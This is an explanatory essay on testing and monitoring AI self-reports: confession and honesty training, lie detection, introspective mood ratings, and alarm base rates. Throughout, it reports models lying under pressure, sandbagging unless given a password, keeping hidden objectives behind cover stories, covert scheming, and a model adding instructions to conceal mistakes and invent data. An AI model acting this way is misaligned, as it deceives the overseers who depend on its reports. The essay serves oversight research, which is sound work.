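Confession training may have made GPT-5 more thorough without making it more honest. Even without it, the model confessed fairly well, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions when they examined its failures. The tests encouraged bad behaviour in the answer but weren't chosen to encourage lying about it afterwards, so there may have been little dishonesty for training to remove. The judge also tended to prefer longer confessions, which have more sentences that could pass for an admission, and false admissions rose slightly on some of the tests. The researchers accept that thoroughness might explain the improvement, though they don't rule out a gain in honesty too.

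An independent researcher who repeated the word-count experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, also found that failures came mostly from not checking. Training made confessions more honest, but when the researcher told untrained models to number every word before writing their reports, most of the false reports disappeared. The researcher rewarded confessions based on an exact count, whereas OpenAI used a weak judge. The researcher also had to prompt the cheating by asking for a word count after each sentence, because the model didn't discover this way of cheating on its own.

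A fairer test of honesty needs models that would otherwise lie. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes five such cases using Claude models. Two used the released version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, under pressure to give false answers. The other three used models given extra training to lie or to hide what they could do. One of these models followed secret instructions written in a simple cipher and denied knowing about them.

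The researchers then trained the models on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with the five cases. In some examples, a model admitted having harmful instructions, and in others, a model admitted that its previous answer had been a lie. The average share of honest responses rose from 27 to 52 per cent, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65 per cent. Progress was slowest with a model that had learned to hide a goal, which was honest 36 per cent of the time after the training, compared with 10 per cent when the researchers used prompts alone.

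Training helped much less with detecting lies after the fact. When Wang and colleagues asked a model whether its own earlier statements were truthful, it achieved an average AUROC of 0.82, and the best trained version reached 0.88. API customers can't use methods that require access to activations, including probes and steering, but those methods did worse than these simple ones.

Asking worked best when the researchers quoted the earlier conversation to the model as text instead of continuing it with a follow-up question. Telling the model that it had written the text did not improve the results. This suggests that the model was mostly judging a transcript using what it knew, rather than recalling an intention.

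In the same study, some admissions were false. One model had learned to give poor answers to maths problems unless the prompt contained a password. When it continued a conversation by writing the user's next message, it pointed out an error after 77 per cent of the wrong solutions, but also after 40 per cent of the right ones. Used as a yes-or-no detector, these messages have an AUROC of only about 0.69.

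Wang and colleagues also tried giving the model a separate honest persona, with special markers around its replies. The method resembles OpenAI's idea of keeping the confession apart from the answer, but it did no better than training the ordinary assistant to be honest. OpenAI's researchers are more optimistic because they can apply confession training throughout a model's normal training, on a far larger scale.

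Results from models trained to lie call for some caution. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that there is often no clear evidence that such models believe the opposite of what they say. If a model has come to believe its false statements, a detector that fails to flag them has not missed a lie. Wang and colleagues checked for this, for example by confirming that a model answered correctly once they removed the pressure, but they concede that the evidence is weaker for the maths model.

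### From small mistakes to hidden objectives

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found that training a model to admit simple factual errors also made it admit hidden objectives. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each, one in which the model answers correctly and one in which it answers falsely. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a copy of a model without seeing its weights.

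They then gave the model long tasks with a second objective that the system prompt told it to keep confidential. As a travel assistant, for example, it had to book only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. In another task, it had to share the user's location with an outside email address indefinitely. In control runs, it had only the ordinary task.

The researchers measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of admissions that were true) with recall (another name for the hit rate):

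F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0. The trained version scored 0.98 and falsely admitted to having one in no more than 1 per cent of control runs. Further questions recovered 28 to 100 per cent of the objective's details, depending on the task. The training didn't stop the model from pursuing the objective.

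The method depended on training the model to make mistakes as well as to admit them. When Li and colleagues trained it only to admit errors already in the conversation, the model no longer revealed any details of its hidden objectives, and detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks. This is probably because GPT-4.1 already admitted such errors 99 per cent of the time, which left almost nothing to correct. Training it only to give false answers reduced that rate to 72 per cent, so the combined training had some dishonesty to correct.

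The wider effect also depended on the admissions matching what the model believed. Another experiment used difficult questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Training it to call its wrong answers false, which was correct but contradicted its beliefs, mostly removed the effect, while training it to call them true restored much of it.

The F1 score is weaker evidence about secret goals than it appears. The hidden objective was written in the model's input, and the researchers counted an admission as correct if the instruction was there, even if the model had failed to carry it out. A goal acquired during training might be much harder for a model to describe. The method also made the model less obedient in general. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, the trained model followed the system prompt 61 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent. Some of the admissions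 may therefore have occurred because the model had become more likely to ignore instructions to keep a secret.

### Models with a reason to conceal

The hardest case for self-report is a model whose goals or instructions give it a reason to lie. In a harder version of their test, Li and colleagues gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it accidentally revealed that it had a second objective. On three of the four tasks, the trained model still revealed as much of the true objective as it had without the cover story. When a separate trained copy judged the original model's conversations instead, detection fell only a little, but the cover story worked better.

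In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained models to call a tool named "report_scheming" when they do something covert, so nobody has to ask. For GPT-4.1, the rate of successful attacks that went undetected fell from 56 to 6 per cent. The self-reporting also carried over from misbehaviour the researchers had requested to misbehaviour they hadn't.

An explicit order to lie can still make a self-report unreliable. In the reproduction with Qwen3-8B, the model confessed honestly when the system prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers or warned that failed answers would count against it. When ordered to claim full compliance whatever the truth, the model admitted only about 3 per cent of its violations, and confession training made no real difference.

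A model could write itself an instruction to conceal its mistakes. *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit*, from Tom's Hardware, describes problems that OpenAI found in testing. Models working on long tasks write summaries of their progress and continue from them. Some had added instructions to conceal mistakes, including one case of inventing missing historical data. A model that continues from such a summary may receive the instruction without the full record of what happened. If a tester then asks what it did, even an honest reply could be incomplete.

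A post on Anthropic's alignment blog points out that lie detectors assess only what a model asserts, and a model can also hide a great deal by leaving it out. OpenAI's format partly addresses this by requiring the model to list every instruction that applied. A customer can compare that list with the instructions in the conversation and notice a missing one, but can't detect an unreported action that left no trace.

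### What an API customer can do

As of October 2026, no provider appears to offer self-reports backed by this kind of honesty training as an API feature. OpenAI described confessions as a proof of concept, and its researchers have said they need to study them further before the company deploys them. Anthropic's researchers describe their honesty training as similar to the company's existing practice, so ordinary Claude models may already have had some of it, but customers cannot tell how much.

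A customer can still ask any model for a report in the same form as OpenAI's. The experiments suggest some ways to word the request:

- Ask the model to check each instruction before it reports, for example by counting the words.
- Begin with a multiple-choice question and move on to open ones. When Li and colleagues left out the opening question, the model denied or refused more.
- Ask whether the answer followed the rules. Questions about harm worked less well, perhaps because models have learned not to call themselves harmful.
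- Try quoting the conversation in a new request as well as asking on a copy of the original.

Quoting worked better for Wang and colleagues, but it may remove hidden reasoning that the model could use in an ordinary replay. Barak and colleagues think access to that reasoning could make confessions more accurate, but say they have not yet tested this.

Models from different providers will answer the same question differently. Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, without extra training, revealed up to 40 per cent of the details of a hidden objective in conditions where GPT-4.1 revealed none. A customer who asked both models the same question and counted admissions would conclude that Claude misbehaved more.

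Where a provider offers fine-tuning, customers could repeat Li and colleagues' training themselves, but they would then be monitoring a changed copy of the model, which might be more likely to reveal confidential instructions to users. Without fine-tuning, customers depend on how the provider trains its model and what the provider does with the admissions. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that developers who use confessions to train away bad behaviour may end up with either a model that behaves well or one that misbehaves and has learned not to confess. Customers would see no admissions from either model.

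## How to test a self-report when the weights are closed

If a model never admits to misconduct, a customer can't tell whether it behaves well or hides what it does. Similarly, a mood rating that never varies may mean that the mood is stable or that the rating doesn't track it. To find out whether self-reports contain information, a tester needs conversations where they already know the truth. An answer key can show whether the model was correct, and a log can show what it did, but no comparable record exists for its mood.

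### Construct validity

Psychologists have the same difficulty with qualities such as anxiety, where no single observation settles how much of it a person has. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a quality a construct and argued that researchers should work out what it predicts and check as many of the predictions as they can. Suppose scores on a questionnaire correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they have just heard that they failed an exam. The questionnaire might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness but not with career aims, anxiety is the better explanation. Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is instead of declaring it valid. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few have followed this advice and that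 the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

A test can also fail by agreeing too well with tests of other things. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. In a 1934 study they used as an example, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates were probably reporting a general opinion of each other, and a model that rates its happiness, interest and focus could be doing something similar.

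These ideas suggest a test procedure that needs only an API:

1. Create conversations that differ in a known way, remove the instruction that caused the difference, and ask the model about itself.
2. Add sham conversations in which nothing relevant differs.
3. Put the same question to an outside reader, a second model that sees only the visible conversation.
4. Ask about other states and about the user.
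5. Repeat the question and reword it.
6. Continue some conversations with the question left in and others without it, and compare what the model does next.

### Creating known differences

An API customer can adapt a procedure that Martorell and Bianchi used to check their probes. They had models rewrite replies under an instruction such as "Please respond in the happiest way possible", deleted the instruction, and ran the probe on the new reply. In all 32 combinations of model and state, replies written under the happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive instruction had the higher average reading.

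A customer who can't read a probe can still test a model's happiness ratings. On each of 100 topics, the model writes the last reply of a conversation twice, once instructed to be happy and once instructed to be sad. The tester deletes the instructions, replays each conversation, and asks for a happiness rating. The AUROC of the 200 ratings measures how well they separate the happy conversations from the sad ones. If the instructions stayed in view, the model could read that it was supposed to be happy and give a high rating. To test self-reports about conduct, the tester needs tasks whose logs show whether the model broke a rule, including many in which it did and many in which it didn't.

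Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar check on a scale of attitudes to the church. Churchgoers and other people should score differently on it, and they did. Cronbach and Meehl expected only rough agreement between groups and scores, because some churchgoers are lukewarm, and thought that too close a match would be suspicious. An AUROC near 1 would be suspicious here too, because it could mean that the instruction filled the replies with exclamation marks and that the rating follows them.

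The main weakness of this step is that an API customer can usually change a model's state only by changing the text it reads. The model keeps nothing between requests, so its activations on the replay come from the words that remain, which another model can also read. If the ratings separate the happy conversations from the sad ones, they depend on the conversation, but they may still provide no information about the model that another reader couldn't infer from the text. Steering avoids this problem because it changes the state without changing the text.

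Where the provider sells fine-tuning, customers can partly get around their lack of access to the weights. A customer could train one copy of a model to prefer risky bets and another to prefer safe ones, then ask both the same question in the same context. Any reliable difference in their answers must come from the weights. But this tests lasting tendencies, not passing states, and training can change more than the tester intends. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, proposed training models on many questions about themselves whose answers are known, in the hope that they would then answer other questions about themselves truthfully. They warn that this training might create or alter the states researchers want to study.

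### Sham cases

A sham conversation follows the same steps as a real test but gives the model nothing to report. In the mood test, the model rewrites its reply under a neutral instruction, and the tester then deletes the instruction. In the conduct test, the model completes the task within the rules. When real conversations are compared with shams, a model that always says yes gets an AUROC of 0.5. Mistral scored close to that in Ferrara's experiments.

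The tester should also include conversations with an irrelevant change, such as replies written under an instruction to be formal. The idea draws on Ferrara's work, which compared meaningful changes to a model's activations with random ones that disturbed its output about as much, so that a model got no credit for merely detecting a disturbance. If a happiness rating falls as far after formal replies as after sad ones, the rating probably reflects style.

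When the ratings don't separate the cases, the tester should work out how large an effect the data leave open. The method in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* gives the highest AUROC that is still plausible:

upper limit = estimate + 1.645 × standard error

With 100 happy and 100 sad conversations, the standard error is about 0.04. An estimate of 0.53 is compatible with guessing, but its upper limit is about 0.60, so the question might still be slightly useful. With ten times as many conversations, the standard error falls to about 0.013 and the upper limit to 0.55.

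Testers can use sham cases to detect a habit of saying yes and irrelevant changes to detect sensitivity to style. Neither test can show whether the model used anything beyond the visible text.

### The outside reader

For this comparison, the tester gives a second model the visible conversation and changes the question from "How happy are you?" to "How happy is the assistant?" Ferrara recommends a fixed rule for the rewording, so that testers don't accidentally make one question easier than the other. He describes three kinds of reader: a fresh copy of the same model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on similar texts. The self-report has to outperform the best of them, because comparing it only with a weak reader would make it look more informative than it is.

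Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds. For example, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) notes that you know you are hungry in a way that nobody else does. Researchers disagree about whether a model needs similar access to count as introspecting. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a less demanding standard, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. One of the paper's examples is a model that correctly inferred its temperature setting from a sentence it had just written.

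In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that a patient who reads a thermometer and reports a fever would also meet this standard. They require the model's method to be more reliable than any an outsider could use with equal or less computation.

Researchers tested four GPT and Gemini models through ordinary APIs at 21 sampling temperatures from 0 to 2. Each model wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the setting. In a second experiment, which used only the higher and lower settings, models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models judged it, and no model did better than guessing.

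This test is a good template for API-only work, but temperature is a poor choice of subject. The software applies temperature after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the network's only evidence of the setting is the text that comes out. We can't infer much from the result about confidence, which depends on an internal state in the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested.

A partial correlation measures how much a self-report adds to the outside reader. It is the correlation that remains between the self-report and the truth after removing what the reader's rating predicts about each. Suppose the self-report correlates 0.45 with the truth, the reader 0.50, and the two 0.80 with each other. Then

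partial correlation = (0.45 − 0.50 × 0.80) ÷ √((1 − 0.50²) × (1 − 0.80²)) = 0.05 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.10

The self-report adds almost no information to the reader's rating, although its correlation of 0.45 looks like decent evidence on its own. The reader's rating already accounts for 25 per cent of the variation in the truth, and adding the self-report raises this only to 25.7 per cent.

The table compares this example with two others.

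| Invented case | Self-report with truth | Reader with truth | Self-report with reader | Partial correlation | Variation explained, reader alone | Variation explained, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large overlap | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 25% | 26% |
| Small overlap | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 25% | 35% |
| Two noisy readings of the same text | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 29% | 32% |

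When the overlap is small, the self-report is no more accurate than before, but it is much more useful because it contains information the reader lacks.

The last row shows how the method can mislead. It assumes the model and the reader both judge only the visible text, each with some random error, so the model has no private information. The partial correlation is still 0.21, because the average of two noisy readings is more accurate than one. A tester can guard against this by averaging several answers from each and by adding a second outside reader. If the second reader improves the prediction as much as the self-report does, the improvement is no evidence that the model has private information about itself.

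Detecting a small partial correlation also takes a lot of data. With 100 conversations, the standard error is about 0.10, so a result of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. A tester would need nearly 800 conversations to have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of that size.

Even a large and reliable advantage over the reader may not come from the model's activations. If the provider passes hidden reasoning from earlier turns back to the model, the model may have read something there that the customer never saw. That information might still be useful to the customer. Where the API permits, the tester can leave the reasoning out of the replay and see whether the advantage disappears.

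### When repeating the transcript is enough

A self-report can be useful even if it only repeats information in the transcript. If a model reports, when asked, that it ignored an instruction 40 pages earlier, the customer doesn't have to read all those pages to find the error. That saves time even if another model could have found the same error. Asking the original model also avoids sending confidential text to a second company, and it may be cheaper because the provider has already stored the conversation.

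For conduct, though, an outside reader that is as accurate as the self-report is usually the better choice. A model that broke a rule may have a reason to deny it, and testing on cases where it had no such reason will overstate how well the self-report works in cases where it does.

The difference also matters if the customer hopes to learn about something that hasn't yet appeared in the text, because a self-report can miss a change that strongly affects the model's choices. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) took three open-weight models working on neutral tasks and steered them along a direction that earlier researchers had linked to descriptions of pain, then asked them what had changed. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, didn't name pain in any of 2,880 steered trials. But when offered one button that deleted the user's photographs and another that turned on a desk lamp, it deleted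 the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials under this steering, compared with 16 to 29 per cent when Ferrara steered it towards sadness.

Ferrara also let the models read their own altered answers without steering them. Across the two smaller models, the steered reports were almost never better than these text-only reports at naming the right emotion. When he also steered the models while they answered the self-report question, an unsteered model recognised the emotion from their answers to the tasks. In that case, a customer would have learned more from the unsteered model than from asking the steered one.

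### Other states and other subjects

A happiness question should separate happy conversations from sad ones better than focused ones from distracted ones. Happy and sad conversations should also differ more in their happiness ratings than in their focus ratings. The table gives invented results for a question that appears to work until the tester asks other questions too. Each number is the average difference in rating between two sets of conversations, on the scale from 0 to 9.

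| Question | Happy minus sad | Focused minus distracted |
|---|---|---|
| How happy are you? | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| How focused are you? | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| How happy is the user? | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The model's rating of its own happiness rises by 2.0 points, but its rating of the user's happiness rises by 1.8, so only 0.2 points of the increase are specific to the model. The focus rating is worse, because it responds more to happiness than to focus.

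In ordinary conversations, the user's mood and the assistant's may actually rise and fall together. The tester can separate the two by writing the user's messages, pairing a cheerful user with gloomy replies and a gloomy user with cheerful ones. The model's rating of its own mood should then follow the mood of the replies. The models Martorell and Bianchi studied might well fail this test, because their ratings of themselves were nearly as closely related to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of the assistant.

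Ferrara's pain experiment suggests another control. While steering the models, he asked them to judge the emotional tone of a neutral passage written by someone else. At high strength, they named pain about as often for the passage as for themselves, and never more than 2.2 percentage points more often for themselves, so the steering had affected their judgement of emotion in general. That doesn't always explain the self-reports, because for sadness and fear the models named the emotion more often about themselves in 6 of 20 comparisons, by 2 to 30 points. After each conversation, an API customer could ask the model to rate the mood of a weather report as well as its own state, and compare how the two ratings change.

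A question can fail on specificity and still be a good question. An instruction to be happy may also make a model more interested, and then both ratings should rise. Cronbach and Meehl note that when two measures don't relate as expected, either measure may be wrong, or the idea behind them may be. A researcher with the weights can check whether the internal directions for the two states are distinct. An API customer can only ask outside readers to rate both states in the rewritten replies, and keep the instructions that mainly changed one of them.

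### Repeats, rewordings and pressure

Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between very similar methods, whereas validity requires agreement between very different ones. Asking a model the same question a hundred times measures reliability, because the methods are nearly identical. Rewording the question makes them slightly less similar, and comparing the self-report with logged behaviour is the most demanding of the three tests.

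Perez and Long give the example of a model that answers no to "Can you feel pain?" and yes to "Are you able to feel pain?" Its answers would be weak evidence about whether it can feel pain. They add that contradictory answers in different contexts could both be true, for example if the model takes on a different character in each. The tester should therefore keep the conversation the same and change only the question.

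Reliability also limits how valid a question can be. If two equally good wordings correlate at 0.49 across conversations, neither can be expected to correlate with the true state at more than √0.49, or 0.70.

A tester can also vary what seems to depend on the answer. Cronbach and Meehl mention studies in which people took the same test under instructions to tell the truth or to make themselves look good to an employer. In half the replays, the tester could tell the model that its ratings go into a routine log, and in the other half that they will determine whether it stays in service. If this changes the rating more than the happy and sad conversations do, the rating mainly measures what the model thinks the ratings are for.

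Perez and Long suggest a related test in which the tester first gives the model a study claiming that AI systems do, or do not, have the state in question. They expect a report based on real access to the state to be fairly resistant to such claims, much as someone with a stubbed toe would not be persuaded that it doesn't hurt. The tester should compare the effect with how easily the model's answers change on other topics, because some models agree with almost anything they are given.

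A change in framing may affect a model's internal state as well as its words. The LessWrong post *fable and mythos model welfare* summarises one such finding for Claude Mythos 5, a closed model. When the question was introduced as an interview from Anthropic's model welfare team, probe readings for joy and tranquillity rose and those for sadness and fear fell. A tester with only an API would see the rating change but couldn't tell whether the model felt different, in whatever sense a probe measures, or only answered differently.

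### Leaving the question in the conversation

The last step checks whether asking the question changes how the model behaves afterwards. It is a partial substitute for reading a probe before and after the question, which would show more directly whether the question had shifted the model's state. The tester makes three copies of a conversation, all ending at the same point. The first continues with the user's next message. The second gets the mood question, answers it, and then gets the same next message. The third gets a neutral question instead, such as one about the length of the last reply. A judge who doesn't know which copy is which then compares the later replies.

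The neutral question is necessary because Martorell and Bianchi found that asking about the length of a reply moved their mood probes about as far as asking about mood. Without a neutral question, a tester might attribute an effect to the question's subject when any interruption would have caused it.

When a self-report is about conduct, the comparison should include violations that occur after the report. A model that has just been asked whether it broke its instructions might follow them more carefully for the next ten turns. A customer may welcome that, but the conversation is no longer a fair sample of how the model behaves when it isn't asked.

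If the copies behave differently, then leaving the question in affected later replies. This doesn't prove that the question changed an internal state, because the extra text could affect those replies in many ways. Finding no difference is even harder to interpret, since the question could disturb the state just long enough to distort the rating without affecting later behaviour.

### From open models to closed ones

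Researchers can compare self-reports with probes on open models, so it is tempting to validate a question there and then trust it on a closed one. The argument has four premises:

1. The probe measures the state that the question asks about.
2. On open models, the self-report follows the probe as it stood before the question.
3. The closed model resembles the open ones in whatever makes the self-report work.
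4. Customers ask the question under the same conditions as the researchers did.

The first premise is plausible but unproven for moods, because a probe may be detecting the tone of the text. The second is false for the best-studied mood questions. Cronbach and Meehl would let one test stand in for another only if the two correlate so highly that neither has much reliable variation of its own. Martorell and Bianchi read their probes both before and after asking. Even in the cases where ratings and probe readings reliably rose together, the reading from before the question explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and the reading from after it explained only about 14 per cent. At present, there is therefore very little validity to transfer for moods. Stated confidence is a better candidate, but customers can test it directly with an answer key.

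The third premise would be doubtful even if a mood question had passed. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, one of the eight models that Martorell and Bianchi tested, a rise of one standard deviation in the interest probe after the question went with a rise of 0.88 standard deviations in the interest rating. In the other seven models, the rise in the rating averaged about 0.18. A researcher who had validated the question only on LLaMA 3.1 8B would have greatly overestimated how much the rating rises with the probe in the others. Changes in wording can also have opposite effects in different models, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found with Llama and Qwen.

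Model size isn't a safe basis for extrapolation either. Among Martorell and Bianchi's LLaMA and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the larger ones gave ratings of themselves that were more distinct from their ratings of the user. But those ratings didn't follow the model's state before the question any more closely, and they weren't more specific to the state in the question. Someone could use these trends to argue either way about a far larger model.

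Closed models may also have been trained in how to describe themselves. Thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic found Opus 5 called its self-reports unreliable 97 per cent of the time, and said 74 per cent of the time that it might be answering positively only because of its training. These statements are also self-reports and may come from training. Either way, Opus 5 may give a very different kind of answer to a question that was tested on a small Llama model.

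The fourth premise fails in obvious ways. Martorell and Bianchi used only one wording to ask about each state, in short English conversations where the models answered immediately. They also compressed the models to save memory. But a customer may have a long conversation with a named assistant that reasons before it answers.

Some measurements transfer between very different objects. Cronbach and Meehl point out that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, although they can't measure both with the same instrument. Physicists can do this because a well-tested theory connects the two measurements. No comparable theory explains how a language model turns its activations into a rating.

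Evidence from a wide range of models could make up for some of the missing theory. Perez and Long argue that a self-report is more credible if many variants of a model agree and less credible if it changes with trivial details of training. A researcher could also leave out one family of models at a time and use the other families to predict how well a question will work on it. If results from Llama and Qwen don't predict those for Gemma, they are a poor basis for predicting Claude's.

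Transfer is also uncertain within a single model. Ferrara trained models to report some injected states and then tested them on others. For many of the new states, the models reported that nothing had been injected. They mostly gave the rest the name of a similar state from their training. This is evidence against Perez and Long's hope that training on questions with known answers would carry over to questions without known answers, though Ferrara used only small models and a small amount of training.

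Open models may be more useful for testing the API-only procedure than for approving particular questions. A researcher could run all six steps on dozens of questions and several open models without using the weights, then use probes and steering to check which questions get answers that follow the internal state. If the questions that pass the six steps usually do, customers would have a reason to trust a pass on a closed model. This still assumes that closed models behave similarly, but the customer would at least have tested the question on the model they use.

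### What deeper access could add

The provider can compare the self-report with the closed model's internals, so it doesn't need to rely on transfer. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out four criteria for an introspective report, based on Lindsey's work. First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must change when the state changes. Third, the state must influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. Fourth, the report must come from some representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words. An API customer can check accuracy where the truth is known and can look for indirect signs of the second and third. Testing those two properly requires the ability to change the activations, and the fourth is difficult to test even then.

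Providers already have many of the tools for such tests. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's long report on the model, lists both self-reports and emotion probes among its methods for assessing welfare. Anthropic also summarizes self-rated sentiment for later models, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But Martorell and Bianchi note that Anthropic compared the ratings with probe readings taken after the question, where the correlations were at most moderate. Readings taken before the question would be more relevant for using the ratings as a monitor.

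For each question that it recommends to customers, a provider could publish:

- the exact wording, model version, reasoning setting and system prompt
- the correlation with a probe both before and after the question
- how far the rating moves when the provider steers the state in question, and when it steers other states
- the false-alarm rate on sham conversations
- the result of the best outside reader on the same conversations

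None of this would reveal the weights. An independent evaluator could produce the same figures through the kind of structured access that Charnock and colleagues discuss. Customers would have good reason to prefer the evaluator's figures, since a company benefits when its models appear content and obedient.

Customers need to know what the probe measures to interpret the published figures. Cronbach and Meehl observe that someone who rejects the theory behind a test can't accept its validation either. A provider might define happiness as the difference between replies written under happy and sad instructions, while a customer means something that could be present in an emotionally flat reply. The provider should therefore also publish the examples it used to build the probe.

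A published question may also lose its value if later models train on it. Cronbach and Meehl, following the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, say that a test remains valid if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but becomes a poor measure if coaching improves only the scores. Training could likewise make a model better at reporting its state, or only better at giving the answer that the validation study rewarded. To tell which had happened, the evaluator would have to keep some wordings of the question secret and repeat the comparison with the model's internals for every new version.

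## Running a monitor on tested self-reports

If a question passed these tests on a closed model, a customer could start asking it in real use. No question about mood has passed them all, and questions about correctness and conduct have passed only some of them on some models, so such a monitor is still mostly a plan. Even if a question passes every test, nearly all the alarms it produces can be false, because the faults it is meant to detect are rare.

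### What an alarm should lead to

Customers can send answers with low confidence ratings to a person or a stronger model for a second look. They can measure how well the ratings work on their own tasks, and a false alarm only leads to an extra check. How confident an answer sounds is not a reliable guide. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Asking the model separately for a confidence rating might bring out some of that doubt, though it could also give a high rating to match its tone.

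If a model admits misconduct, a reviewer should check the logs. The admission alone shouldn't trigger a penalty or shut anything down, because models sometimes admit things they didn't do. If the model denies misconduct, the customer should still run the checks they would otherwise make. OpenAI likewise describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

Mood ratings currently justify nothing more than recording them in a research log. When Ferrara injected pain states into models, asking the models revealed almost nothing about those states, even though they could still be read from the activations where the models formed their answers. So a year of steady mood ratings would be poor evidence that nothing had changed.

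A mood rating could still be a useful predictor. Martorell and Bianchi cite a 2023 study by Coda-Forno and colleagues in which anxiety-inducing prompts raised models' reported anxiety, and most of the models also gave more biased answers. A customer could test whether reported anxiety predicts biased answers in a current model and, if it does, monitor it to predict bias without claiming that the model is anxious.

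Which questions to ask also depends on the model. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* points out that a model that can report on its processing related to truthfulness but not on its arithmetic needs a different monitor from a model with the opposite strengths.

### Which conversations and which turns

A customer can track an average by measuring a random sample of conversations, but finding individual faults requires checking every conversation in which a fault would matter. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are faulty, a random sample of 1,000 will contain one faulty conversation on average, and more than a third of samples that size will contain none.

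Many customers would want to do both, by checking all their high-risk conversations and a small share of the rest. The average then has to account for the unequal sampling. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 conversations are high-risk, with an average rating of 3, and the customer measures all of them. The customer also measures 980 of the other 98,000, which average 1. The plain average of the 2,980 ratings is 2.3, but the average for all conversations is about 1.04.

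The best turn to ask at depends on the question:

- Ask about confidence straight after the answer.
- Ask about conduct at the end of a task and before any step that the model can't undo, such as a payment. In long tasks, ask before the model replaces the conversation with its own summary, because the summary may leave out what it did.
- Ask about mood at the same turn in every conversation. Martorell found that ratings drifted over ten turns even in ordinary conversations, so a change in the length of conversations could otherwise look like a change in the model.

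Overnight replays are enough to track averages. If the model's answer to a question is meant to stop a payment, the question has to be asked before the payment is made, which makes the user wait.

### Baselines and alarm limits

A rating of 3 means little until the customer knows what ratings the model usually gives. The baseline is the average and spread of the ratings over a period with no known problems. Each combination of model version, reasoning setting, system prompt and task needs its own baseline. For example, a model may rate its chance of having broken a rule higher when helping with tax returns than when writing birthday messages, simply because tax has more rules.

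For single conversations, the alarm limit usually depends on how many conversations people can review. If they can read 50 a day, the customer can set the limit so that about 50 exceed it. Graded test cases then show how many faults this limit misses, and the customer can decide whether that is acceptable.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a customer checks 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are faulty. The question has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It flags 80 of the 100 faulty conversations and 4,995 of the 99,900 good ones. Of the 5,075 alarms, about one in 63 is real. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take nearly 850 hours.

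In general, with hit rate *h*, false-alarm rate *f* and a share *b* of faulty conversations,

share of alarms that are real = *hb* ÷ (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The share *b*, called the base rate, can be even lower than in the example. Anthropic reports that one kind of misconduct by Opus 5, aimed at completing the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (single outputs from the model). At a rate of 0.01 per cent, or ten faults per 100,000 completions, the same question would flag eight faults and about 5,000 good cases.

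The example also makes an optimistic assumption about how well the question separates good cases from faulty ones. If ratings for good and faulty cases follow bell curves of equal width, a hit rate of 80 per cent with 5 per cent false alarms requires an AUROC of about 0.96. The table compares this with the 0.61 that Hayes and colleagues found for stated confidence and the 0.82 that Wang and colleagues found for models judging their own earlier statements. The other columns are calculated from the bell curves, with the limit set to give 5 per cent false alarms.

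| AUROC | Hit rate | Share of alarms that are real, 0.1% faulty | Share of alarms that are real, 20% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 11% | 0.2% | 35% |
| 0.82 | 36% | 0.7% | 64% |
| 0.96 | 80% | 1.6% | 80% |

The last column shows why self-reports are more practical for finding wrong answers than for finding rare misconduct. If a model gets one answer in five wrong, even a weak confidence rating produces alarms worth reviewing, although it misses most of the errors. If a fault occurs once in a thousand conversations, a single alarm from any question in the table is not good evidence that the fault occurred.

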